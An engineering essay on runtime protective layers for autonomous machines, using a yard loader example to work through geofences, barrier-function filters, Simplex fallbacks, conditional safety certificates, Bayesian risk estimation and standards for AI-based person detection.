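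Robot makers have the most detailed rules for this method. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-2 only listed speed and separation monitoring as one of four ways for people and robots to share a workspace, while the 2025 edition sets it out in detail. The new edition also requires minimum performance levels for specific safety functions, but it does not cover yard loaders.

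### Geofences and rules about other vehicles

A geofence is a boundary on a map that the machine must not cross, such as the edge of a footpath. At 4 m/s on dry ground, the loader has to begin stopping 6 m before the line, plus an allowance for errors in its own position. On wet ground its speed is limited to 3 m/s, so the same 6 m is enough. The same idea applies on a smaller scale to heavy robot arms. In *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the limit lies a set margin inside the real wall and ceiling, and the calculation allows for errors in how the arm follows its commands.

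The main advantage of a geofence is that it works without detecting anyone. It protects a worker in dark clothing behind a stockpile as well as one in a bright vest, as long as both stay on their side of the line. It does not protect a person who has crossed the line, and a positioning error shifts the whole fence.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, comes from the car industry. Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance systems, published it in 2017 to turn the duty to drive carefully into formulas. Its best-known rule sets the gap to a vehicle ahead. During the response time T the following vehicle may still be accelerating at up to p. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the vehicle ahead brakes at a rate of at most B:

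gap = vT + pT²/2 + (v + pT)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the vehicle behind and u is the speed of the vehicle ahead. Suppose one loader follows another, both at 4 m/s, and assume p = 1, b = 2 and B = 3 m/s². The gap is then 4.5 m. If the loader ahead could stop instantly, the last term would disappear and the gap would be 7.2 m.

RSS shortens the gap by 2.7 m, but only by assuming that the loader ahead cannot brake harder than 3 m/s². If that loader drives into a concrete block, it will stop faster than assumed and the loader behind may hit it. The approach makes sense where vehicles behave predictably, but it helps less with people on foot, who can turn round within a step. Schneider and colleagues add that physics-based criteria, including RSS and limits based on time to collision, do not account for how road users react to one another.

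### Filters that correct commands

With a protective stop, the main controller has either full control or none. A safety filter instead changes each command as little as it can. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h that expresses how far the machine is from the edge of the safe region. It is positive inside the region and zero at the edge. The filter accepts a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −γh

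where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and γ is a constant that the designer chooses. The machine may approach the edge, but ever more slowly as it gets closer, and at the edge itself h may not fall any further.

Take the loader driving towards a wall at distance d, with speed v and a braking rate b of 2 m/s². To keep the example short, it leaves out the response time and keeps the 1 m margin:

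h = d − 1 − v²/(2b)

This is the distance left over after full braking. If the loader accelerates at a rate u (negative when it brakes), h changes at the rate −v − vu/b. Putting that into the inequality and solving for u gives

u ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

With γ = 0.5 per second and the loader at 4 m/s, the results are:

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 10 m | 0.5 m/s² |
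| 13 m | 8 m | 0, so the loader may hold its speed |
| 9 m | 4 m | −1 m/s², half braking |
| 5 m | 0 | −2 m/s², full braking |

If the main controller wants to hold 4 m/s, the filter starts to brake gently at 13 m. With γ = 1 it would start at 9 m and brake harder. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents this tuning as a main advantage over older industrial filters, which typically intervene only at the edge of the safe region.

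In this one-dimensional case, the filter only has to take the smaller of two numbers, the main controller's command and the limit. A robot arm with six joints near a moving person needs an optimisation program that finds the safe command closest to the main controller's command in every cycle. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, such a filter also needs up-to-date measurements with justified error bounds, a physically possible corrective action, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. A Simplex-style fallback is therefore still necessary.

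Researchers disagree about which design runs more smoothly. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter with switching between controllers and expect filters to avoid it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) report in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that filters chatter too, because small fluctuations near the edge can repeatedly turn the constraint on and off. They prefer Simplex partly for that reason. Both effects are plausible, so a manufacturer should test either design for chatter.

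For the example loader, the sensible base is a protective stop and a geofence, because engineers can check both with a stopwatch and a tape measure. Adding a filter or a speed ramp in front of them can make stops rare. Schneider and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which the safety argument depends on the last and simplest layer, and the outer layers should ideally work so well that it never has to act.

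### Tests on physical machines

Jäger and colleagues tested a Simplex layer on a wheeled robot that had to follow a path. The robot's main controller had been trained to imitate another controller, and the researchers injected faults. They report that the layer kept the robot within its safety limits. The layer's decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case, which is less than a tenth of the control period. Designers should budget for the slowest cycle, since the worst case took almost 150 times as long as the average. The longest time measured in a test is not a proven maximum. Staying near a path is also easier than avoiding moving people.

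Singletary, Cohen and colleagues' *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a protective layer for a modified F-16 that blends the pilot's command with a verified backup manoeuvre. The backup's share grows from 0 to 1 as the aircraft approaches a limit on acceleration or altitude, or the edge of a geofence. With the US Air Force Test Pilot School, the team flew 14 test scenarios in five flights. Pilots tried to break the limits, and the layer kept the aircraft within them in every test. This is stronger evidence than a demonstration with a cooperative pilot, but 14 scenarios are too few to establish the failure rates that performance levels require.

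The most instructive results for machines near people come from Parma and colleagues, who worked with a Universal Robots UR10e arm. They compared a conventional speed and separation module with two controllers based on a barrier function that also uses the person's measured acceleration. In simulated runs of 15,000 seconds with recorded human movements, the results were:

| Controller | Laps completed | Target points reached |
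|---|---|---|
| Conventional module | 41 | 100% |
| Barrier function, free to leave the path | 994 | 62.9% |
| Barrier function, limited deviation from the path | 789 | 92.9% |

On the real arm, the version with limited deviation had an average path error of 1.1 cm, against 2.3 cm for the other. However, when a person moved quickly towards the arm, h became negative while the arm was still moving towards the person, because it could not reverse quickly enough. Parma and colleagues call this a potentially hazardous state and suggest a larger margin. They conclude that the method mathematically guarantees safety, but this can hold only within the model's assumptions about human movement and the arm's abilities.

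The optimisation program also failed to finish in time in 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. Each time, the controller repeated its previous command. The program ran in Python on a desktop processor, which falls far short of a control unit with performance level d.

### How a protective layer fails

Parts shared with the main controller are the protective layer's most dangerous weakness, because the layer may fail just when the controller needs correcting. If both use the same scanner and mud covers its window, neither detects a worker in the yard. Both channels then show an empty yard, so comparing them raises no alarm.

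Shared causes of failure can greatly increase the chance that the main controller and the runtime layer both miss a person. Suppose each misses a person in one encounter in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both miss the person once in a million encounters. If 5% of the misses have a cause that affects both channels, such as mud or low sun, both miss the person about once in 20,000 encounters, roughly fifty times as often.

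A monitor and a complex function can share processing in ways that are hard to spot. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) examines where to draw the boundary between them in such cases. In the loader, the main controller's software might remove dust from the scanner data before passing the data to the monitor. That software is then part of the safety function, so the manufacturer has to verify it to the same level as the monitor or give the monitor its own data.

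Sharing a processor creates a similar problem. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and that safety depends on the monitor and the fallback running correctly in every cycle. If a busy route planner on the same processor delays the monitor by half a second, the gap to a walking person shrinks by a further 2.8 m. Separate hardware avoids this. The layer can also send a regular "heartbeat" signal that holds the brakes open, so the springs apply them if the signal or the power fails.

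A fallback that never runs can fail unnoticed. The better the outer layers work, the less often the loader brakes fully, so corroded discs or a stuck valve may go undetected until an emergency. The remedy is to test the fallback deliberately, for example with a full stop from 4 m/s at the start of each shift. The loader should stop 4 m after the brakes act. If it needs 5 m, it is braking at only 1.6 m/s².

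With a trigger at 11 m, the loader must brake at 1.76 m/s² or more to avoid touching a walking person, so a 12% loss in braking uses up the entire 1 m margin. A 3% downhill slope takes away about 0.3 m/s², which would be enough by itself to use up the margin. Such errors in the braking model show up in the records before anyone is hurt, as stopping distances that grow from week to week or differ between parts of the yard. Hobbs and colleagues add that predictions of a recovery manoeuvre become more sensitive to errors the further ahead they reach, which is a good reason to keep the fallback short.

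*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that runtime checks can replace verifying a fallback in advance. This is useful for groups of aircraft, whose escape manoeuvres are complicated. The checks still rely on a model of the machine, so they would not reveal worn brakes unless someone updates the model. For a loader that only has to stop, advance verification and regular brake tests are simpler.

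### Spurious stops and bypassing

A protective layer that stops the machine for no reason may give no protection, because staff find a way round it. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot, in a study of the F-16's collision-avoidance system, expected pilots to switch it off after a single false pull-up. Its developers accordingly put doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. In 1995 they had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, they set the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before a recovery would come too late.

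Even a tiny rate of false detections causes many unnecessary stops. If the loader's monitor checks for people ten times a second during 4,000 working hours a year, it makes 144 million checks. One false detection per million checks would stop the loader 144 times, or about once every 28 working hours. Requiring two detections in a row removes most random errors, but it delays the stop by 0.1 seconds and adds 0.56 m to the separation distance. This requirement does little against dust or rain, which can cause false detections for several seconds at a time.

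Engineers may find signs of bypassing, such as tape on a scanner, a changed setting, or a series of restarts that the supervisor authorised within a second or two, too quickly to have checked the area. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 requires safety settings to be protected against unauthorised changes, including with checksums that reveal an altered value, and gives guidance on preventing people from bypassing safeguards at manual loading stations. Locks and checksums don't remove the motive for bypassing, so the manufacturer should also record the cause of every stop and correct the most common causes of false stops.

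The F-16's developers let pilots turn off its protective system, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this increased trust. That lesson does not apply to the yard, because a pilot who turns the system off mainly risks his own life, whereas a supervisor who did so would endanger the people on foot.

### What fixed limits cost in output

Operators may object that a layer with fixed limits always allows for the worst case, so the machine stops or crawls unnecessarily. Parma and colleagues' simulation supports this complaint. Over 41 laps, the conventional module held the arm to an average of 15% of its planned speed.

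That figure reflects an arm with a person moving around it, and other workplaces lose far less. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), the stop zone consists of spheres around the robot's links that grow with the robot's speed. Total production time rose by 11% compared with running without any intervention, and it rose more under a conventional scheme that slowed the robot according to distance. The loss depends largely on how often people come near, which a manufacturer can measure before choosing a protective layer.

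Design can also prevent much of the loss. If the loader drives a 10 m stretch at 2 m/s instead of 4, it loses 2.5 seconds, plus a little for braking and accelerating. A full stop with a one-minute wait for the supervisor loses as much time as two dozen such slowdowns. Slowing down early therefore saves more output than shortening the stopping distance, as long as it prevents most of the stops. A shorter response time also helps, since each tenth of a second saved reduces the separation distance by 0.56 m.

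The layout of the workplace matters just as much. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* tracks where people walk in a robot cell and maps the occupied areas. It uses the map to propose new safety zones and compares them with the old ones on cost, cycle time and use of space. A yard manager could do the same with a week of camera records and might find that moving one footpath removes half the stops. The zone designers, not the machine, make these changes, so the limits stay fixed during operation.

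The loader uses a single 13 m trigger for both surfaces, chosen to suit 3 m/s on wet ground, so it still stops 2 m earlier than necessary when the ground is dry. To recover that distance, the protective layer would need a reliable way to detect dry ground.

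## Adjusting the limits to the current situation

A loader with fixed limits must either drive every day as if the ground were wet or depend on someone to tell it when the ground is dry. Schneider and colleagues propose dynamic risk management, in which the machine determines this from its own measurements. The manufacturer still works out and justifies the possible limits in advance, and the runtime layer selects the one that fits the measured conditions.

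The approach can also improve safety rules that the main controller already follows, such as keeping the RSS gap to the vehicle ahead. Engineers set the RSS parameters during development, and human drivers often violate the resulting rules in ordinary traffic, so a machine that obeys them can be overcautious. Dynamic risk management would adjust the parameters as conditions change.

### The loop

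The runtime layer repeats four steps:

1. Monitor. The layer collects information about the surroundings, from its own sensors and from outside sources such as yard cameras. It also collects information about the machine, such as the result of a scanner's self-test.
2. Assess the risk of the situation (dynamic risk assessment). The layer observes the features that influence risk, projects how they will develop, and rates the result. A worker 20 m away who is heading for the loader's route counts for more than one who is walking away from it.
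3. Assess the machine's present capabilities (dynamic capability assessment). How hard can the loader brake now, and how far can it detect a person?
4. Adjust the behaviour (dynamic risk control). The layer plans a new speed limit or trigger distance and applies it.

Schneider and colleagues adapted this cycle from research on self-managing computer systems, where engineers call it MAPE-K (monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge). The knowledge consists of models that the manufacturer builds beforehand and the machine evaluates while it works.

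Risk and capability need separate assessments because the same fault can be harmless in one situation and deadly in another. If the loader's rear scanner fails, the loader can no longer detect people behind it, which matters only if someone could be there. Schneider and colleagues expect separate assessments to let a machine keep working with certain faults while the risk is low, and to let it lower the risk through tactical choices, such as a route that avoids the canteen. They add that uncertain perception can affect both assessments, so engineers have to divide the uncertainty carefully between them.

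### The example loader on wet ground

At 4 m/s the loader needs 11 m of separation on dry ground and 18.2 m on wet ground, but it detects people only at 15 m. The highest safe speed on wet ground follows from the speed formula for a distance of 15 m and a braking rate of 1 m/s²:

v = √(1.6² + 0.5² + 2 × 14) − 0.5 − 1.6 ≈ 3.45 m/s

With its speed rounded down to 3.4 m/s, the loader needs 14.7 m, which is just within its detection range. Its specification limits it to 3 m/s on wet ground because it uses a 13 m trigger. Driving at 3.4 m/s would require moving the trigger out almost to the limit of detection.

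A layer that cannot detect whether the ground is wet has to apply the wet limit all year, so the loader drives 15% slower than necessary on dry days. A 100 m run then takes 29.4 seconds instead of 25. If filling and emptying the bucket take another 25 seconds per run, the loader moves about 8% less material.

Classifying wet ground as dry is worse than the opposite mistake. The next table shows what happens if the layer does this and lets the loader drive at 4 m/s while a person walks towards it.

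| When the layer triggers the brakes | Shortfall in separation distance | Loader's speed at contact |
|---|---|---|
| On first detecting the person, at 15 m | 3.2 m | 1.0 m/s |
| At the dry-ground trigger, 11 m | 7.2 m | 2.3 m/s |

The layer should assume the ground is wet until it has good evidence that it is dry, because wrongly assuming wet ground wastes a few seconds, while wrongly assuming dry ground can lead to someone being crushed. A brake test at the start of the shift is weak evidence by itself, since rain can begin ten minutes later or a worker with a hose can wet one corner of the yard. The manufacturer could allow the dry limit only while a recent measured stop, a rain sensor and a ground sensor all indicate dry ground, and withdraw it as soon as any of the three readings is missing or out of date.

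### Conditional safety certificates

Fraunhofer IESE's main tool for assessing capabilities is the conditional safety certificate, or ConSert. Unlike an ordinary certificate, which covers one fixed set of assumptions, a ConSert contains several safety guarantees, each tied to its own conditions, in a form that software can evaluate while the machine works. Safety experts or an authorised body check the argument behind every guarantee before release, so the machine only selects guarantees that people have already examined.

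Each condition is either a demand or runtime evidence. A demand is a safety property that another system has to guarantee, for example that a tractor will not accelerate by itself. Runtime evidence is the yes-or-no result of a check during operation, such as whether the temperature is within range. Boolean logic (combinations of "and" and "or") connects the conditions to each guarantee.

*Digital Dependability Identities* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2015) explains the method with a tractor and a round baler, which rolls cut hay or straw into bales. The baler takes over the tractor's speed and steering. When a bale reaches its preset size, the baler stops the tractor and ejects the bale, and the operator can then restart the process. An optional scanner on the front of the tractor measures the row of hay ahead. The tractor, baler and scanner may come from different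 manufacturers, and nobody can analyse every combination in advance. Products already on the market worked only for fixed pairs of machines that their makers had analysed together.

The baler's manufacturer builds the ConSert as follows:

1. It analyses the hazards of the whole combination, because the example assumes an industry agreement that makes it responsible for the combination. One hazard is that the stationary tractor sets off by itself.
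2. It rates the risk under ISO 25119, the safety standard for farm machines' control systems. Near housing, where bystanders might be exposed for 1 to 10% of the operating time, the function that prevents the unwanted start needs agricultural performance level d. Elsewhere, with exposure of 0.1 to 1%, level c is enough.
3. It defines levels of guarantee. The highest allows full automation everywhere. The middle one allows it only in certain areas, or with restrictions. The default, which the baler can always grant, permits neither automated steering nor acceleration from standstill.
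4. It works out which demands and runtime evidences each guarantee needs.

On the farm, the operator couples the machines and selects the automatic mode. The evaluation starts with the devices that depend on no others and ends with the baler, which determines what it can guarantee. If the tractor guarantees only level c, for example, the baler could allow full automation in an open field but not beside a playground.

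To know which area it is in, the combination needs a satellite position and an annotated map. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues acknowledge that this mechanism must itself be safe, but for the example they simply assume that someone has achieved this. The loader has the same problem with its evidence for dry ground. A ConSert for the loader might look like this, again with assumed values:

| Conditions that must all hold | Speed limit |
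|---|---|
| Ground confirmed dry, recent stop at 2 m/s² or better, detection range 15 m | 4 m/s |
| Recent stop at 1 m/s² or better, detection range 15 m | 3.4 m/s |
| Recent stop at 1 m/s² or better, detection range at least 8 m, as in fog | 2 m/s |
| None of the above | Standstill |

The logic is simple enough for engineers to develop with conventional safety methods, and Schneider and colleagues expect it to reach high integrity without much difficulty. In 2015 the developers of ConSerts still said they lacked the required maturity. The 2024 paper reviews more than ten years of research and application. It also notes that the method is limited because engineers have to sort unknown conditions into variants they can foresee. If diesel on the ground halves the wet braking rate, none of the loader's speed limits is safe, and the layer will detect this only at the next stop.

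*Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) rates the hazards of driverless depot vehicles separately for speeds below 10 mph and speeds of 10 to 25 mph, and for depots that restrict pedestrian access and depots that do not. Engineers make these ratings in advance, but a ConSert (conditional safety certificate) could apply them during operation, for example by using locked gates as runtime evidence that pedestrian access is restricted.

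### Estimating risk with Bayesian networks

Yes-or-no conditions are better for checking brakes and scanners than for predicting what people will do. A careful driver estimates how likely a worker is to step out from behind a stockpile, using clues such as the time of day. Reich and Trapp (2020) criticise earlier methods for ignoring such knowledge about the environment. Those methods mostly predict what others will do from how they are already moving. SINADRA (situation-aware dynamic risk assessment) instead uses causes that make a movement likely before it starts. For road vehicles, its inputs include road layout, lighting, weather, traffic rules and the interactions between road users.

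The inputs feed a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a table of probabilities. When the machine observes some of the variables, it uses the rules of probability to update its estimates of the others.

A small network for the loader shows the inference. Assume that a worker is behind a certain stockpile 1% of the time in ordinary hours and 20% of the time at shift change. A sensor registers whether the canteen door has opened in the last minute. It has done so in 90% of the cases in which a worker is behind the stockpile, and in 10% of the others. In ordinary hours, an opened door raises the probability of a worker there to

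0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 8.3%

If one in ten of these workers steps out just as the loader passes, the results are:

| Situation | Worker behind the stockpile | Worker steps out as the loader passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hours, door closed | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Ordinary hours, door opened | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| Shift change, door closed | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Shift change, door opened | 69% | 6.9% |

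The probability of an encounter varies about 600-fold for the same stockpile and loader. SINADRA makes this kind of inference as one step in a chain. The software first identifies the type of situation, and the network then predicts what the other party intends to do. From that prediction, the software generates a range of possible paths with their probabilities and rates the risk of the machine's planned behaviour against them.

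An open-source prototype from 2021 runs this chain in the CARLA driving simulator to estimate the risk that the vehicle in front will brake. It shows that software can turn observed clues into a risk rating. It covers only one kind of event on simulated roads, so it is not evidence that the probabilities would be right in a yard.

Those probabilities come from experts, data or both, and errors in them are hard to notice. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, a 2025 proposal that uses Bayesian networks for risk assessment during design, warns that a simplified network can be inaccurate when it leaves out a variable that several others depend on. In the yard, rain could make workers hurry with their heads down and also blur the camera image. A network that treats these effects as unrelated would underestimate the risk in the rain. *LADRI* (2024) replaces the Bayesian network with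 machine learning that predicts risk from driving data. This may capture patterns no expert thought of, but a trained model is harder for an assessor to interpret than a table of probabilities.

### Results from warehouses and drones

The application closest to the loader is a project with the Japanese company Hitachi on mobile warehouse robots. According to *Engineering Dynamic Risk and Capability Models to Improve Cooperation Efficiency* (Reich, Gerber and colleagues, 2022), existing safety concepts either keep people and robots apart or stop a robot whenever its planned path overlaps a worst-case zone around a worker. The project replaced the fixed zones with ConSerts and SINADRA. Fraunhofer IESE predicts a 20% reduction in the robots' movement time where people and robots move in similar directions.

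That is a favourable case, since a person walking alongside a robot closes the gap slowly. The figure also comes from selected examples in simulation, reported by the institute that developed the method. It supports the claim that worst-case zones waste time, but it does not measure whether the robots stayed as safe.

In *Safe, Secure and Dependable Multi-UAV Systems for Search and Rescue Operations* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025), ConSerts combine the results of several monitors on three search drones to determine whether each drone may continue or must hold its position, return to base or make an emergency landing. Mission-level software then determines whether the remaining drones can take over the task of a drone that can no longer continue. SINADRA estimates how serious it would be to have missed a person, and a drone scans the area again if the rating is high.

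In a test of the response to a battery fault, overheating cut one drone's charge from 80% to 40% after 250 seconds. Without the new technology, the drone immediately abandoned its mission for a battery change, which took an estimated 60 seconds. With it, the drone flew on until its estimated probability of failure reached 0.9, at about 510 seconds, by which time it had finished its mission. Availability was about 91%, compared with 80% without the technology.

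Nikolaou and colleagues count this as a gain in reliability as well as availability. The hard decision was choosing the threshold, which the ConSert only applied. Risking a drone with a 90% chance of failure may be acceptable over empty ground when someone is lying injured nearby, but the same threshold would be indefensible above a crowd.

*Risk-Aware Safety Filters with Poisson Safety Functions and Laplace Guidance Fields* (2025) describes a safety filter that adjusts protection on a smaller scale, enlarging the zone around an obstacle as the obstacle moves faster. The filter converts the obstacle's speed r into a risk score r/(r₀ + r), where r₀ is a reference speed. If r₀ is 1.6 m/s, a person standing still scores 0, someone walking at 1.6 m/s scores 0.5, and someone running at 3 m/s scores about 0.65. The zone also stretches in the direction the obstacle is moving.

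*Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (Katranis, Plahl and colleagues, 2025) estimates the hazard from a robot arm's speed, its distance from parts of the body and the orientation of the person's head. Head orientation is a rough substitute for the eye contact that loader drivers used to look for. A worker who faces the loader may be reading a sign behind it, so the fact that someone seems to be looking should not be a reason for the loader to speed up, though it could reasonably slow down for someone who is looking away.

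### How far to trust an adjustable limit

Supporters argue that dynamic risk management restores the judgement lost when machines no longer had a driver, who would slow down after rain but not in an empty yard. They also see fixed limits as an economic obstacle. Fraunhofer's *Neues Paper*, a notice about related work on dynamic safety management, says that strict worst-case assumptions would make it impossible to develop autonomous systems at reasonable cost. In *Dynamic and probabilistic safety zones for autonomous mobile robots operating near humans*, Saffre, Hildmann and colleagues (2024) expect static zones to become more wasteful as the number of machines grows and the number of workers falls, because there will more often be nobody to protect. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that fixed thresholds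 transfer easily between AI systems but restrict what those systems can do.

The main objection to adjustable limits is that a misjudged situation removes protection when someone needs it. An adjustable limit depends on a correct assessment of the situation, whereas a fixed limit designed for wet ground still works if every sensor is wrong about the weather. If the layer mistakes wet ground for dry once in a year of 4,000 working hours, its rate of dangerous failures is 250 times the highest allowed at performance level d.

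Low risk estimates can also mislead. With the door closed in ordinary hours, the small network estimates a chance of about 0.01% per pass that a worker steps out. But if the loader passes the stockpile 200 times a day under those conditions, a worker will step out in front of it about every 45 days. If the layer had raised the speed limit because the estimate was low, it could not stop the loader in time.

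*LabGuard* (2026), a system for laboratory robots, calculates a runtime risk score from speed, proximity, chemical hazard and uncertainty, using weights that its designers chose by hand. The score's stated purpose is mainly diagnostic, and it provides no formal safety guarantee. In *ReSonAte* (2021), the system can start a contingency plan when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold, such as stopping a car or bringing an underwater vehicle to the surface. If the system underestimates the risk, the plan starts too late or not at all.

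Schneider and colleagues accept much of the objection, so they leave responsibility for safety with a simple last layer. They call it "an open research question" whether engineers can find measures for AI-based risk models that are as effective as those for conventional software.

This concession limits the gain in speed. If the last layer always assumes wet ground, it has to hold the loader to 3.4 m/s in any weather, and the 15% loss remains. If it permits 4 m/s on dry ground, the function that detects dry ground becomes part of the last layer and needs the same performance level as the brakes, so an unreliable ground sensor cannot be used to recover the lost speed.

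For the example loader, ground conditions are the better basis for an adjustable limit. Engineers can measure braking directly, test the sensors with a hose and make the wet limit the default. The maker should raise the limit to 4 m/s only after showing that the whole chain of evidence meets the required level. Until then, the loader can use the ground sensor only to slow down earlier or choose a smoother route within the wet limit.

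Estimates of where people will go are harder to verify, because people's routes through a yard change when the canteen schedule does. The layer can still use them, but only to make the loader more cautious, by slowing it below its fixed limits at shift change or sending it round the other side of the stockpile. If an estimate is wrong, the loader may lose some time or miss an extra precaution, but it keeps the protection it would have without the network.

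## Using learned perception in the protective layer

The loader's protective layer needs the distance to the nearest person, so its sensors have to tell a person from everything else in the yard. A driver or supervisor can do this by sight, but a laser scanner only measures distances to surfaces, and its readings for a worker and a concrete post can look much the same. On an open route this hardly matters, because the loader can stop for any object. But the loader has to drive into a stockpile to fill its bucket, and it could never reach the pile if the layer stopped it for every object within 13 m.

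### Why engineers turn to machine learning

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al., 2026), a white paper from the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, argues that machine learning is most useful where nobody can write an exact specification, but that the lack of one also makes the result hard to check. Its example is the question of what defines a human. A worker may kneel, carry a ladder or be hidden behind a stockpile except for a shoulder, so engineers train a neural network on many labelled images instead of writing rules.

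Kurzidem and colleagues apply this to a robot arm in a hall that workers share with driverless vehicles. A light curtain would stop the arm for both workers and vehicles. The arm has to stop for a person but keep working when a vehicle passes, because the researchers do not count a collision between the arm and a vehicle as a safety hazard.

### Why the reliability grades fit badly

Engineers developed performance levels for parts that break and for software written to a specification. The certificate of a safety radar sold by Leuze, for example, gives a rate of 1.56 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 64 million hours. That rate includes faults inside the radar but not cases where a fully working radar fails to detect a person.

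A network also runs on hardware that can fail, but its typical dangerous error is a missed detection while every component works. The network is then inadequate rather than broken, like the scanner whose view a stockpile blocks. Reviewers cannot find such errors by comparing the program with a specification, because the training data take its place. Kurzidem and colleagues consider it impossible to derive definite performance requirements for the model at the start. They instead collect data, train, measure and correct in repeated rounds until the evidence supports a safety argument. A written description of the operating limits, including how fast people walk, reach and accelerate, guides their data collection.

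IEC 62998-1 covers part of the gap. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard addresses how dependably sensors detect people under environmental influences and links its classes to performance levels. iTeh Standards' *Varnost strojev* (2026) lists a draft European edition.

### TR 5469 and its successor

In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition. The report provides information but sets no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot claim conformity with it. It notes that some safety standards explicitly forbid AI.

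TR 5469 offers an example of a classification with two scales. The usage level describes what the AI does. For the loader, the levels might look like this:

| Use of AI | Usage level |
|---|---|
| Network detects a person and triggers the brakes | A1: part of the safety system, can decide automatically |
| Network checks the scanner window for dirt and reports it | A2: part of the safety system, cannot decide |
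| AI tool generates the braking software during development | B1: development only, the resulting function can decide |
| AI tool suggests test scenes during development | B2: development only, the function cannot decide |
| Network slows the loader early, while a conventional sensor can protect people without it | C: outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it |
| Network schedules battery charging on a separate computer | D: outside the safety function, with no effect on it |

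The technology class describes how well engineers can assure the AI. Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods where those standards fall short, and nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods for Class III. One network can contain elements of several classes. The software libraries that run its calculations may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely Class II or III.

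At levels A1 to C, the scheme accepts Class I technology under existing standards and Class II with suitable extra requirements, but offers no route for Class III. Engineers must also finish training before release, so a detector that kept learning from the yard's pictures would not be accepted at these levels. Only level D allows all three classes and learning during operation.

The route planner is again hard to classify. One of TR 5469's examples of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, and a planner that steers around people does that. To claim level D, the manufacturer would have to show that the protective layer is adequate however badly the planner performs.

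A technical specification, TS 22440, is meant to turn this material into requirements. Part 1 contains the requirements (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*), part 2 the guidance (BSI, *New Work Item Proposal*) and part 3 examples (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*). Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, and DIN still listed part 1 as a project in May. Kurzidem and colleagues, whose institute helps to write the specification, say that nobody can apply it yet. Until it can be applied, manufacturers have no agreed test for accepting a learned detector, although they do have a vocabulary for describing one.

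### How many misses are too many

If the loader has to brake for two people an hour and its camera network fails to report one in 10,000 of them in time, there will be 2 × 0.0001 = 0.0002 dangerous misses an hour, or 0.8 in a year of 4,000 hours. The limit for performance level d is 0.000001 dangerous failures an hour.

The manufacturer could add a second detection channel that misses one person in 1,000 and stop the loader if either channel reports someone. The combined miss rate depends on whether the two channels miss the same people.

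| Arrangement | Dangerous misses per hour | Compared with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.0002 | 200 times the ceiling |
| Network and an independent second channel | 0.0000002 | One fifth of the ceiling |
| The same, but both channels share 1% of the network's misses | 0.0000022 | 2.2 times the ceiling |

The shared misses alone account for 0.000002 an hour. Improving the second channel would therefore not bring this arrangement below the ceiling, even if that channel caught everyone else. Three other changes would:

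- reducing the shared part from 1% to 0.4%
- improving the network to one miss in about 22,000 encounters
- reducing encounters from two an hour to fewer than 0.9.

The comparison with level d is only illustrative, because the rate in ISO 13849-1 covers failures of the control system, not people a working sensor misses. But a worker is hit in both cases, so the manufacturer needs some target for misses, and the level d ceiling gives an idea of how small it should be. Probabilistic targets are in dispute. In *AI at work*, Becker, Junginger and colleagues (2021) called the idea of probabilistic acceptance criteria, then under discussion for TR 5469, "as promising as it is controversial".

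The assumption that the loader's channels share only 1% of the network's misses may also be optimistic. The certificate for the Leuze radar uses common-cause factors of 5% and 2% for hardware faults. Those factors don't cover people missed by a camera, but if the channels shared 5% of the network's misses, the total would be about ten times the ceiling.

### How independent channels come to share misses

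Two channels can share misses without a common part or a common design error, simply because the same conditions are bad for both. Suppose the loader's encounters divide as follows:

| Conditions | Share of encounters | Network misses | Second channel misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 75% | 1 in 100,000 | Practically none |
| Rain or dusk | 20% | 1 in 5,000 | Practically none |
| Thick dust | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
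| All conditions | 100% | About 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The average miss rates match the earlier assumptions. If the channels were independent overall, both would miss one person in 10 million. But in dust both miss one in 50,000, even if their misses there are independent. Since dust accounts for 5% of encounters, both miss one person in a million overall. At two encounters an hour, that is 0.000002 dangerous misses an hour, which is twice the ceiling and the same as in the example with 1% shared.

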